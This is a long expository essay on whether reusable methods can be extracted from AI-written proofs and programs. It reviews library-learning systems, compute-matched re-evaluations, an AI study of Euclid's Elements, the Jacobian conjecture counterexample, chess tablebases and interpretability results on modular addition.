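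One of their examples is a 1968 problem from the Putnam competition for university students. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The problem is to show that for any list K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, there is a compact set of rationals that doesn't fit inside any of them. For each n, the proof picks a rational qₙ that is within 1/(n + 1) of zero but outside Kₙ. The set made up of 0 and all the qₙ is compact because the qₙ converge to 0. It doesn't fit inside any Kₙ because it contains qₙ, which is outside Kₙ.

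The AI-written Lean proof took 86 lines. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, reduced it to 84 by moving the compactness argument into a lemma, but the lemma still applied only to rationals that approach zero at this exact rate. Proof-Refactor's version took 52 lines and had two general lemmas:

- Every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set.
- If the nth term of a sequence is always within 1/(n + 1) of x, the sequence converges to x. This holds in any space with a notion of distance.

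The extracted lemmas look like ones that belong in a library. Fu and colleagues compared Proof-Refactor with Claude Code on 108 AI-written proofs of Putnam problems. A language model graded the results on five qualities, including reuse. Proof-Refactor averaged 4.19 to Claude Code's 3.75 on the 96 older problems, and 4.27 to 3.96 on the 12 from 2025. In a human review of 28 problems, the version judged better matched the model's choice 75% of the time.

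The reuse grade is an opinion about how well one file uses its own lemmas and Mathlib's. Each file was self-contained, so the experiment didn't test whether the convergence lemma would help with any other problem.

### Turning reasoning traces into instructions

Finished proofs leave out most of the work behind them, so some researchers extract strategies from reasoning traces instead. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model solve a problem, criticize its own written reasoning, and then write short named instructions, which they call behaviors. One behavior, `systematic_counting`, is to count possibilities digit by digit to avoid missing cases or counting them twice.

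One test of the method used the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 1,457 behaviors based on the 60 problems in the 2022 and 2023 exams and 16 reasoning traces for each problem. A search program then picked the 40 most relevant behaviors for each problem in the 2024 and 2025 exams and added them to the prompt. Across these exams and a second set of problems, adding behaviors shortened the models' output by up to 46% without lowering accuracy.

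The AIME result is good evidence that the instructions work on held-out problems. The saving doesn't count the tokens needed to read 40 behaviors each time, though Didolkar and colleagues point out that reading is much cheaper than writing and a system can process the behaviors in advance. But many of the behaviors are standard material, such as the inclusion–exclusion principle for probability problems: add the chances of two events, then subtract the chance of both. A model can state this principle without having studied any traces, so the handbook may work mainly by reminding the model of the right fact at the right time.

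Didolkar and colleagues also report that behaviors raised accuracy by up to 10% compared with asking a model to critique and revise its answer. This comparison is weaker because the behaviors came from 16 earlier attempts at the same problem, while the other method revised a single attempt.

In a third experiment, they trained smaller models on solutions written with the help of behaviors. These models did better than others trained on ordinary solutions to the same problems, even though neither group saw any behaviors when tested. The accuracy of the training solutions can't explain much of the difference, because 44.4% were correct in one set and 42.7% in the other. The behavior-guided solutions evidently helped the smaller models in some other way, but the experiment doesn't identify which behaviors, if any, they learned.

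By 2026 many AI agents were using *skills*, files of instructions for a type of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) measured their effect on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and software. Skills that people had selected raised the success rate by 16.6 percentage points on average. But *SoK* (2026) describes an evaluation on the same benchmark in which skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered the success rate by 1.3 points. So the models could follow good instructions but couldn't reliably write them. Newer systems may do better. For example, SkillGen, mentioned in *SkillJuror* (2026), learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

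### Libraries that nobody borrowed from

LEGO-Prover is designed to accumulate knowledge as it translates natural-language proofs into formal ones for Isabelle. One part of the system suggests helpful lemmas and writes the proofs, while another proves the suggested lemmas, adapts old ones and stores them all in a shared library. The paper reports that LEGO-Prover solved 50% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, compared with 39.3% for a simpler baseline, and attributes the improvement to the reusable lemmas.

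In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for reused lemmas. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs. Only one appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in more. A search by lemma name, which allows for small changes to the text, found six reused lemmas, each reused once.

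The same paper examined TroVE, which solves word problems by writing Python programs and saves useful functions for later. After 3,201 questions from the MATH benchmark, TroVE's libraries contained 15 functions. Correct solutions reused two of them: a test for perfect squares once and a test for primes twice.

A larger study, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues' *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (2026), ran LEGO-Prover with five language models. They gave it 1,583 lemmas in the prompts for successful proofs. By name, four of these appeared in more than one proof. The models did use lemmas, just not repeatedly. With Llama 3.1, for example, 231 of the 721 lemmas appeared in at least one proof. One lemma that another proof copied almost exactly was

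(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) … = 3^(2ⁿ) − 2^(2ⁿ)

where the product on the left has n factors. This is true and completely solves one competition problem, but it is hard to think of a second problem that needs it.

The LEGO-Prover paper anticipated part of this criticism, saying that many lemmas can't be reused directly but are "very helpful as reference examples". To check this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of each lemma's text reappeared, in order, in the proofs. They found many cases where one proof had adapted a lemma, but hardly any where two proofs had adapted the same one. They got a similar result when they compared meaning instead of wording, because a lemma typically resembled one proof closely and every other proof much less. Both measures could still miss proofs that borrow only a loose idea from a lemma.

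TroVE did reuse functions on questions about tables. In three runs with Llama 3.1, correct solutions called a function for adding up a column 2,326 times and one for finding the most common value 1,447 times. But Python already has functions for both. Other functions in TroVE's libraries were wrong. For example, `is_cube` checks whether x³ = x, which is true only of −1, 0 and 1.

### What happened when the baseline had the same budget

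Although their libraries did little, the systems scored better than their baselines, mainly because they used more computing. LEGO-Prover uses 6 to 14 times as much per attempt as Draft-Sketch-Prove, the simpler system its developers compared it with, because it also creates and revises lemmas. Comparing the two after the same number of attempts ignores this difference.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues repeated the comparison with LEGO-Prover limited to about the same total cost as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of miniF2F problems solved.

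| Language model | LEGO-Prover, full budget | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, baseline's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 27.8 | 19.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8 | 35.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 29.0 | 8.2 | 15.7 |

At equal cost, LEGO-Prover clearly won only with Llama 3.1. The first three rows of the table come from 10% or 20% of the test problems, so small differences there mean little. LEGO-Prover may need time for its library to grow, so the researchers also kept its full budget and gave the baseline more attempts. The results were similar, with the baseline usually doing as well or better. With Llama 3.1, the extra attempts closed more than half of the gap.

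To investigate the remaining gap, they stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing lemmas between problems, but still let it propose, prove and revise lemmas for the problem at hand. It solved 30.9% of the problems without sharing and 29.0% with it, so its advantage with Llama 3.1 didn't come from a library either. The researchers suspect that Llama 3.1 is better at revising a proof than at writing one from scratch.

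TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question and takes a majority vote. Its developers reported an accuracy of 20% on MATH, compared with 12% for a baseline that simply asks the same model for a program. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave the baseline 15 attempts too, and it reached 24%. TroVE scored 22% when they reran it, and 25% after they fixed a flaw in how its code counts votes. Its remaining advantage of one percentage point over the baseline was not statistically significant.

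AgentOptimizer, the third system in the 2026 study, learned more substantial functions and did reuse them. One calculates the volume, slant height and surface area of a cone. But reuse doesn't guarantee better results. With GPT-4o, AgentOptimizer solved 64.2% of geometry problems for $11.22, while a baseline without a library solved 66.3% for $1.28.

The developers of the three systems do not seem to have published a reply. Both the 2024 and 2026 papers thank Zhiruo Wang, TroVE's first author, for helpful conversations, and the 2024 paper calls the original claims sensible. It also suggests, in the systems' defense, that MATH may offer little to reuse, because its questions are varied and Python's standard libraries already cover much of what they have in common. The models in these experiments were also small or are now old, so the results are weak evidence about what the best models of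 late 2026 could do with a library.

More recent systems have produced mixed results. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri et al., 2026) compared agents that learn skills while using websites with a plain agent that could take more steps. In one set of tests, the plain agent succeeded 48.6% of the time with about 106,000 tokens per task, while a skill-learning agent succeeded 47.4% of the time with about 146,000. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) reports that its system, EvoLib, consistently outperformed methods without a library across a range of computing budgets, on problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament. LEGO-Prover's developers should have made this comparison. But LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 also beat its baseline with the same amount of computation, without benefiting from reuse, so EvoLib's advantage alone doesn't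 show that its library is responsible.

### How to test an extracted strategy

An extracted strategy should recur in correct solutions to different problems, help with problems unrelated to its source, and improve results enough to justify the resources it uses. Removing it should make results worse.

A measure of reuse has to define what counts as using a skill. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, distinguishes between making a skill visible to an agent, retrieving it, loading it, following it and succeeding at the task. LEGO-Prover's prompts contained far more lemmas than its proofs used, so counting retrieved lemmas would have greatly overstated reuse. Counting only the skills an agent opens could understate their influence, since Zhang notes that a skill's description can change an agent's behavior even if the agent never opens the skill. A count should also exclude anything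 that a standard library already provides, such as TroVE's column sums, which would otherwise be counted as a great success.

The held-out problems should differ more from the source than they would under a random split. Strat2Rocq passed a test on theorems from the same projects but failed one on theorems from other projects. Someone studying OpenAI's October manuscripts could extract lemmas from some families of results and test them on other families.

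The right cost comparison depends on the question. Zhang points out that someone deciding whether to switch on a finished tool may reasonably compare results with and without it, including the extra computing it uses. But someone who has a fixed budget, or who wants to know whether the strategies themselves caused the improvement, should give the baseline the same amount of computing. Extracting LLM2Ltac's tactics with DeepSeek-V3.2 had a one-time cost of about $109, which is little if CoqHammer then uses them on thousands of theorems. Reading AgentOptimizer's library, however, typically adds 17% to 40% to the cost of each new solution.

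The best way to test whether a strategy helps is to remove it and change nothing else. In 2024, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped TroVE from using its library but let it keep all 15 attempts. Its accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. Comparing problems where a system used a strategy with problems where it didn't would be misleading, because the system may use its library only when a problem is hard.

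Even a well-designed removal test can mislead a researcher who looks at individual problems. Zhang gives the example of an agent that has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, with or without a skill. If the agent attempts each task three times with the skill and three times without, the skill will appear to do harm on about 34% of tasks by chance. *SoK* reports that results were worse with skills on 16 of 84 tasks in SkillsBench, but chance may explain some of those 16.

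### Whose strategies are they?

Strat2Rocq's developers say they extract a model's "internal proof strategies". They reason that if a model gets from some premises to a conclusion without intermediate steps, it must be applying a strategy it already has. They compare this to seeing that a + b + c equals c + b + a without working through the laws of addition.

But some of the lemmas may come from the corpus. The model sees everything in the file before the theorem, including lemmas that people wrote. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, CoqHammer failed to prove that an interval containing a number isn't empty. The project already had an equivalent lemma, but CoqHammer hadn't selected it. Strat2Rocq reworded that lemma, and CoqHammer selected the new version. The improvement came from rewording mathematics that a person had already written.

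Other lemmas may come from the request to generalize. Fang and colleagues tested a version of Strat2Rocq that asked for lemmas directly, without a proof in words. The number of lemmas fell from 4,583 to 1,670, but CoqHammer proved 936 theorems. That is 56 more than without lemmas, nearly half of the full system's gain of 118. So a large part of the benefit doesn't depend on how the model proves theorems.

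The LLM2Ltac paper makes a more modest claim, that the model brings out strategies already present in human proofs. But its models also add material that isn't in the proofs. The one-line proof about binary numbers contains nothing about lists, so the part of the tactic that handles lists came from the model. Two models also produced very different numbers of tactics from the same proofs. A mathematician who wants useful tactics would welcome such additions, but they make it harder to tell what the corpus contains.

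An investigator could separate these sources by changing one at a time. If a second model extracts the same lemma from the same worded proof, the lemma is probably in the proof and not just in the first model's summary. If a human proof of the theorem also yields the lemma, the lemma isn't distinctive of the AI system. If the lemma disappears when the prompt leaves out the rest of the file, it probably came from the rest of the file. Fang and colleagues replaced Claude with OpenAI's o3-mini, but o3-mini wrote its own proofs, so this tested whether the whole method works with another model. CoqHammer proved 987 theorems with o3-mini's lemmas, 998 with Claude's and 1,019 with both sets. The two sets were therefore useful for mostly the same theorems. The models could share strategies, or they could only have read the same files.

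Even a lemma that clearly comes from a model's own proof may not describe how the model found the proof. The model may have carried out a step internally that is missing from the text, and written reasoning can differ from the process that produced it. Fang and colleagues suggest that if a prover with such lemmas ever matched a language model's performance, it could explain how the model proves theorems. But two systems can prove the same theorems in different ways, just as completing the square and trying whole numbers can solve the same equations. Strat2Rocq has extracted lemmas that a model can state and prove when asked, and CoqHammer can use them whether or not the model ever used them itself.

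## What have studies of AI-written solutions found?

Most of the tools described so far search a corpus for reusable methods, but a corpus is also evidence about its author. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published a study in which three AI models proved every proposition in Euclid's *Elements*. They concluded that AI has its own style, which they call "building from the ground up". The AI proofs do differ from the traditional ones, but the study's main figures probably depend heavily on how citations were recorded in each set of proofs.

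### Euclid's 465 propositions, proved again

The *Elements* suits this kind of comparison because it is self-contained. It starts from 142 foundations (132 definitions, 5 postulates and 5 general principles called common notions) and proves 465 propositions in order. The human baseline was a version of Thomas Heath's English translation that records what each proof cites.

For each proposition, a model received the statement and an inventory of everything it could cite, but no human proof. It had to write a step-by-step proof and list every element it used. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted all 465 propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted them once each. Opus made 26 genuine errors in its 1,395 proofs and fixed each one when told what was wrong. It got no proposition wrong in all three runs. Automated checks found no errors in the newer models' proofs.

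Li and colleagues compared citation lists using the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one proof cites propositions 1.4, 1.5 and 1.8 and another cites 1.5, 1.8 and 1.26, they share two items out of four, so the similarity is 0.5. The average similarity was about 0.68 between two Opus runs and about 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. About 40% of Opus's citations were to foundations, compared with 13% of Heath's.

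An AI judge also compared each proof with Heath's and classified it as following the same route, perhaps in more or less detail, or a different one.

| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in total | 1,889 | about 3,575 | over 4,900 | over 4,900 |
| Share that are to propositions | 87% | about 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Average words per proof | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
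| Proofs by a different route | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |

The models differ a lot. GPT-6 Astra departed from Heath's route most often, but its proofs were nearly as short as his. Fable almost always followed Heath's route but used more than twice as many words.

### Do the models build from the ground up?

Li and colleagues think the models construct arguments from foundations where a person would cite a later, more established result. But the models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath leaves many steps uncited and never cites 82 of the 142 foundations. Adding two uncited foundations per proposition to his record would raise the share of foundations from 13% to just over 40% and eliminate the gap with Opus.

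The number of citations to propositions also fits this simpler explanation. A model that replaced established results with foundations should cite fewer propositions than Heath, but all three models cite more. The percentages in the table work out to about 1,640 such citations for Heath, 2,150 for Opus, 2,600 for GPT-6 Astra and 2,900 for Fable.

The share of a model's citations that go to foundations is a poor indicator of which route its proofs take. Fable is the best test case. According to the judge, 93% of its proofs followed Heath's route. Opus departed from that route nearly four times as often, yet about the same share of its citations went to foundations.

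Complete lists also lower the similarity to Heath. Suppose a model reproduces one of Heath's proofs exactly, and lists his four citations plus four foundations that he used without mentioning. The similarity is then only 4/8 = 0.5. Opus listed nearly twice as many citations as Heath overall, so even if its lists had included every one of his, the average similarity would have been somewhere around 0.53. An observed value of 0.37 is less dramatic when the ceiling is 0.53 instead of 1. The figure of 0.68 compares one model with itself under the same instructions, so we would expect it to be high. (Similarity between different models was also generally higher than similarity to Heath, but those models had the same instructions too.)

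Li and colleagues ran several further checks, most of which don't separate the two explanations:

- They removed the foundations and found that the models still cited earlier, more distant propositions than Heath did. But Heath can leave an early proposition uncited as easily as a definition.
- They told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, which made almost no difference. If it still had to list everything it used, the foundations would have stayed on the list whatever route it took.
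- Where the routes differed, 47% of the citations found only in Opus's proof were to results that Heath's own citations ultimately depend on. They take this as a sign that both proofs use the same underlying logic. But nearly everything in Euclid depends on the early definitions and propositions, so a random selection of early results might score well too, and they give no such baseline.

Another prompt gave GPT-6 Astra a table of theorem statements from earlier books, and the model's similarity to Heath rose slightly. This suggests that the models in the main experiment had to recall what some of those theorems said, which would give them a reason unrelated to style for relying on definitions.

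The different routes are much better evidence of a style, because a longer list can't turn one argument into another. They made up 27% of Opus's proofs overall, and 69% where Heath's own proof was longest. One example is Proposition 5.18, which says that if a : b equals c : d, then (a + b) : b equals (c + d) : d. Heath's proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction with the help of three earlier propositions. The AI proof cites none of these and works directly from Euclid's definition of equal ratios. Under that definition, a : b equals c : d if, for all whole numbers m and n, comparing ma with nb always gives the same result (larger, equal or smaller) as comparing mc with nd. A direct argument of this kind can go as follows:

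1. To compare m(a + b) with nb, subtract mb from both. This leaves ma and (n − m)b.
2. By the definition, that comparison gives the same result as comparing mc with (n − m)d.
3. Add md to both. This gives m(c + d) and nd, so the two new ratios also meet the definition. (If n is no larger than m, the first quantity is the larger one in both comparisons.)

This proof does build from the ground up, and it is arguably the clearer one. It is harder to tell how often the other different-route proofs resemble it. Two experts sampled 18 of the different-route proofs and confirmed that all of them differed from Heath's, though they marked four as borderline. They didn't sample the proofs the judge classed as following Heath's route, so the judge may have missed some differences there.

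A fairer test would have the same annotator list everything used in each of the AI's and Heath's proofs. It would also need more than one human author, since Heath can't represent the variation among human mathematicians, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Two people independently proving the propositions in the *Elements* might well agree with each other no more than Opus agrees with Heath.

Formal proofs avoid the problem of uncited steps, because a proof assistant must check every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares each formal proof with its cut-free form, a much longer version that uses no lemmas. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the logical compression available, while proofs in Mathlib achieved 73%. Part of that gap comes from automatic tactics, since the figures are 55% and 86% among proofs that use none. These results support a weaker version of the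 claim about Euclid, namely that AI systems use intermediate results less than people do. Mathlib is a demanding standard, though, since its contributors write and revise proofs so that others can build on them.

### Programs that people can read

Some AI systems answer a mathematical question with a program, which can be easier to learn from than a proof. FunSearch, introduced in 2023, and its successor, AlphaEvolve, both use a language model to rewrite programs and an automatic scorer to pick the best ones for the next round. For example, to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four points, the system changes a program that constructs the network rather than changing the links one at a time. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) point out that many attractive mathematical objects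 have short descriptions as code, while the far more numerous irregular objects that almost meet the requirements may have none. The search therefore favors objects with a pattern, and that pattern is written out in the program's code.

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, which a person can read in full. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 problems and found that how much people could learn from a program depended on what they had asked the program to do.

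In *search mode*, each program starts from the best object found so far and has a limited time, such as 100 seconds, to find a better one. Early programs explore widely, and later ones make small repairs, so the search often produces a chain of specialized programs, each of which improved on the last one's result. People can't easily interpret these programs, even with the complete code, but they can study the final object. For an arithmetic version of the Kakeya problem, that object inspired a further paper by Terence Tao, who also co-wrote the study.

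In *generalizer mode*, one program has to solve a problem for every size n, and the scorer tests it on a range of sizes. A program that only stores a good answer for n = 11 fails at n = 12, so a high-scoring program usually has to contain a general construction. This mode is harder for AlphaEvolve, but Georgiev and colleagues say it gave some of their most exciting results. One program, for a problem about Nikodym sets, led to another paper by Tao. Another constructed Kakeya sets over finite fields, which are sets that contain a line in every direction in a geometry with finitely many points. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that this construction always works and derived a formula for the size of the set. A third, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean.

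*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a more traditional division of labor for AlphaEvolve, in which mathematicians design the scoring, interpret the constructions as conjectures, and prove that patterns found in finitely many tests hold in general. The Kakeya result shows that AI systems can now do some of that interpreting. But the proof was about a construction that already worked for every size, which AlphaEvolve had written only because people asked for one.

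### Methods recovered from a single counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps from n complex numbers to n complex numbers. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives. If this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map must also have a polynomial inverse, so it would never send two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

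On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. One of the map's three formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and the other two are only somewhat longer. Its Jacobian determinant is always −2, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. Anyone who knows calculus can check this quickly, but doing so doesn't show why the map works. Tao (2026) observes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which cancel here. A typical polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map.

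Tao rebuilt the counterexample, with as few coincidences as possible, from an operation that schoolchildren learn: multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic.

1. *The map sends several points to one place.* A cubic with three roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is t − 1 times t² − 5t + 6, but it is also t − 2 times t² − 4t + 3, and t − 3 times t² − 3t + 2. Three different pairs therefore have the same product.
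2. *Nearby pairs have different products.* Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale by setting a quantity called the resultant to 1. The resultant is zero when the two factors share a root, so this also keeps their roots apart. Now suppose we start from t − 1 and its partner, change both slightly, and see only that the new product has roots 1.01, 1.98 and 3.02. The linear factor's root must be 1.01, and the rest follows.
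3. *The inputs can be described by three free numbers.* The factors at + b and ct² + dt + e have five coefficients. Fixing the resultant removes one degree of freedom, and Tao removes another by requiring the t² coefficient of the product, ad + bc, to be 1.

The third step could easily have failed, because a set defined by two equations is usually curved in a way that rules out such a description. If a is not zero, there is no difficulty, because the equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, they reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. Three new coordinates cover both cases, and writing the multiplication in them gives Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variable. Tao calls the single solution b = c = 1 "a key miracle" and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this choice of condition works.

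Others found a geometric description of the same map within four days. A point outside a parabola lies on two of its tangent lines, and for some other curves a typical point lies on three. The description starts with an operation that takes a point on such a curve and a distance, and returns the point reached by moving that distance along the tangent. Since three tangents pass through a typical point, three inputs lead to it. The operation's determinant is zero only when the distance is zero, and a change of variables cancels the factor responsible, leaving a constant. David Speyer named the method the *tangent sweep*. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that Gallagher had already published an infinite family of counterexamples the day after Alpöge's announcement.

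Gao then extended the tangent sweep from plane curves to surfaces in higher dimensions and used it to build new counterexamples in four and five dimensions. Adding an unused coordinate to Alpöge's map would also give a four-dimensional counterexample, so Gao proved that no polynomial change of coordinates turns the new maps into the old ones with unused coordinates added. This is much stronger evidence of reuse than most library-learning systems have produced, and Gao started from only one solution. The main idea is Gao's own, but Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing.

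*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives a third route. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how a person could have found the counterexample without AI. He started from the fact that one of Alpöge's formulas factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No formula in an invertible map can factor into nonconstant polynomials, because substituting the inverse turns the formula into x, which has no such factorization. So it was enough to find a map with a constant determinant and a formula that factors. Van den Essen chose x + x²y + x³z as that formula, made the other two linear in z, and took the simplest option at each choice. The last unknown had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only root is −2/3, and the result was essentially Alpöge's map.

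Hindsight helped here, because a former student had pointed out the significance of the formula that factors. Someone who hadn't seen the answer might have given up long before the last equation, since the simplest choices weren't guaranteed to lead anywhere.

We now have three methods that lead to the same map: multiplying polynomials, sweeping tangents and making simple choices. Mathematicians can learn from all three, but the methods can't all be how Claude found the map, and perhaps none of them is. When van den Essen first saw the example, it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at it.

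### Perfect chess without a plan

The counterexample was a single solution, but it was small, explicit and close to mathematics that experts already knew. By contrast, the corpus for chess endgames is complete and free of errors but hard to learn from. An endgame *tablebase* gives the result of correct play for every position with a given number of pieces, currently up to seven including the kings. Many tablebases also give the number of moves that the stronger side needs to win. To play the stronger side perfectly, a computer looks up the position after each legal move and picks a move that leads to the lowest number.

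The program that builds a chess endgame table follows a known procedure. It starts from the checkmate positions and works backward, marking those one move away, then two, and so on. The table also includes drawn and lost positions, whereas OpenAI's October manuscripts leave out failures. Yet a player who reads a thousand entries sees moves and numbers but no reasons. A complete table is enough to infer the strategy when a short rule accounts for the answers, as François Charton found with a network trained to compute greatest common divisors, but nobody knows a short rule that picks the fastest win in most chess endings.

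One reason is that the fastest win often isn't the easiest to explain. Beginners learn to win with king and rook against king by shutting the lone king into a smaller and smaller rectangle. This plan works from any normal starting position, but it can take more moves than necessary, so the moves in the table depart from it whenever another line is even one move faster. A learner who tries to match every move in the table has to explain all these exceptions.

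In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) wanted play that resembles a human expert's, achieving each goal reliably but not necessarily as quickly as possible. Their method divides an ending, such as king and queen against king and rook, into stages with different objectives. For each stage, it learns a separate formula for judging positions, and a program searches a few moves ahead for positions that score well.

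Even then, people had to help turn the table into something teachable. In 2009 Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Sadikov and Bratko studied the notoriously difficult ending of king, bishop and knight against king. They described extracting knowledge from tablebases as extremely difficult, and their learning program relied on a chess expert to explain why particular positions were good or bad. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead looked for new concepts inside the network of AlphaZero, a superhuman program that had taught itself chess.

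## Do solutions determine the method that produced them?

No corpus of solutions, however large, can by itself identify the method that produced it. For example, the three routes to the Jacobian counterexample all produce the same map. But some kinds of evidence rule out most of the candidate methods. One researcher, without looking inside a neural network, found a rule that predicted nearly all of its answers, both right and wrong.

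### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A solution records a result and not the search that led to it.
2. Different procedures can produce the same result.
3. Therefore, a corpus of solutions can't single out the procedure behind it.

The first premise is true of most finished proofs and programs, but not of Peano's logged moves, which are both a solution and a trace.

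The second premise is trivially true, because we can change any procedure without changing its answers. For example, we can make it count to a hundred before it answers, or run it in advance and store the answers in a table. The conclusion therefore holds for every corpus, and would still hold if OpenAI had published 722,000 manuscripts instead of 722.

But a corpus that can't single out one procedure may still rule out many, and most of the remaining ones are implausible. Inferring the method is difficult when two plausible procedures fit the corpus, as they did for the equation solver.

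A corpus covers a limited number of problems, so it does not determine how the system would answer others. Even a corpus that covered every problem would not determine how the system gets its answers.

### What a finite experiment leaves open

Edward Moore proved a theorem about the first of these gaps in 1956. It concerns finite state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and move from one to another with each input. Moore showed that whatever experiment someone performs on such a machine, other machines would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would tell them apart. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes the theorem and explains the proof.

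A sealed box has a button and a lamp. For 1,000 presses, each press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. A box with two states would behave this way, but so would a box with more states that counts the presses and leaves the lamp off forever after the 1,000th. As Fields explains, a rule inferred from a finite record could be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Observations can therefore establish only a minimum number of states.

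Moore's result applies to what he called "a completely unknown machine", and it changes if the observer knows even a little about the machine. If the observer knows that the box has at most 500 states, 500 presses are enough, because by then the box must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it can only repeat itself. Fields also stresses that an observer can still build a model of a machine and test it further. The theorem rules out only the claim that the model is complete.

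Unlike Moore's experimenter, who chooses the machine's inputs, someone reading a published corpus can't choose which problems the system is given, and whoever selected them may have left out the most informative ones.

### The same answers by different means

If we had a system's answer to every possible problem, Moore's difficulty would disappear, but we still wouldn't know how the system gets its answers. Psychologists face the same problem because they can't read a person's program either, so the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced two terms for it. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he calls a theory *weakly equivalent* to a person if it accounts only for which outputs follow which inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if it also describes how the person produces those outputs. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* adds that strong equivalence requires the same basic operations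 as well as the same program.

Pylyshyn uses arithmetic as an example of how different methods can produce the same solutions. A computer and a schoolchild get the same sums, but the computer works in binary, using operations that children aren't taught in school.

Completing the square and the equation solver's search are weakly equivalent on its three original equations, but not on all quadratics.

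Pylyshyn also describes an imaginary box that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after a particular longer pattern. The box is sending English words in Morse code. A single pulse is E, a double pulse is I, and the longer pattern is C, so the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". A program that reproduces this behavior would be easy to write but would reveal almost nothing about the box.

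The same mistake is easy to make with a corpus of proofs. If most of a system's proofs about whole numbers use induction, the reason may be the nature of whole numbers rather than anything about the system. Pylyshyn's remedy is to give the same box different material. If it sends French or German instead, the pattern disappears, so the pattern didn't come from the way the box works. With proofs, we can also compare different provers on the same theorems.

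### Two ways to add on a clock

Neural networks trained on the same task have learned two different procedures for it. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo 59. This is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock, where the count restarts after the last hour.

Both kinds of network in the study place the numbers around a circle. A procedure called the *Clock* then adds the two angles, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply its inputs, as in the formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

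The other procedure, the *Pizza*, takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The table shows how this works on an ordinary clock face with a radius of 1.

| Numbers | Sum on the clock | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 3 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 7 and 11 | 6 | 9 o'clock | 0.50 |
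| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

When the sum is 6, the midpoint always lies on the line from 3 o'clock to 9 o'clock. Each sum has its own line through the center, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line nearest the midpoint. This requires absolute values but no multiplication. The last two rows show the method's weakness. If the numbers are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is the center, which lies on every line.

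No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs can also cause errors. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got them all right.

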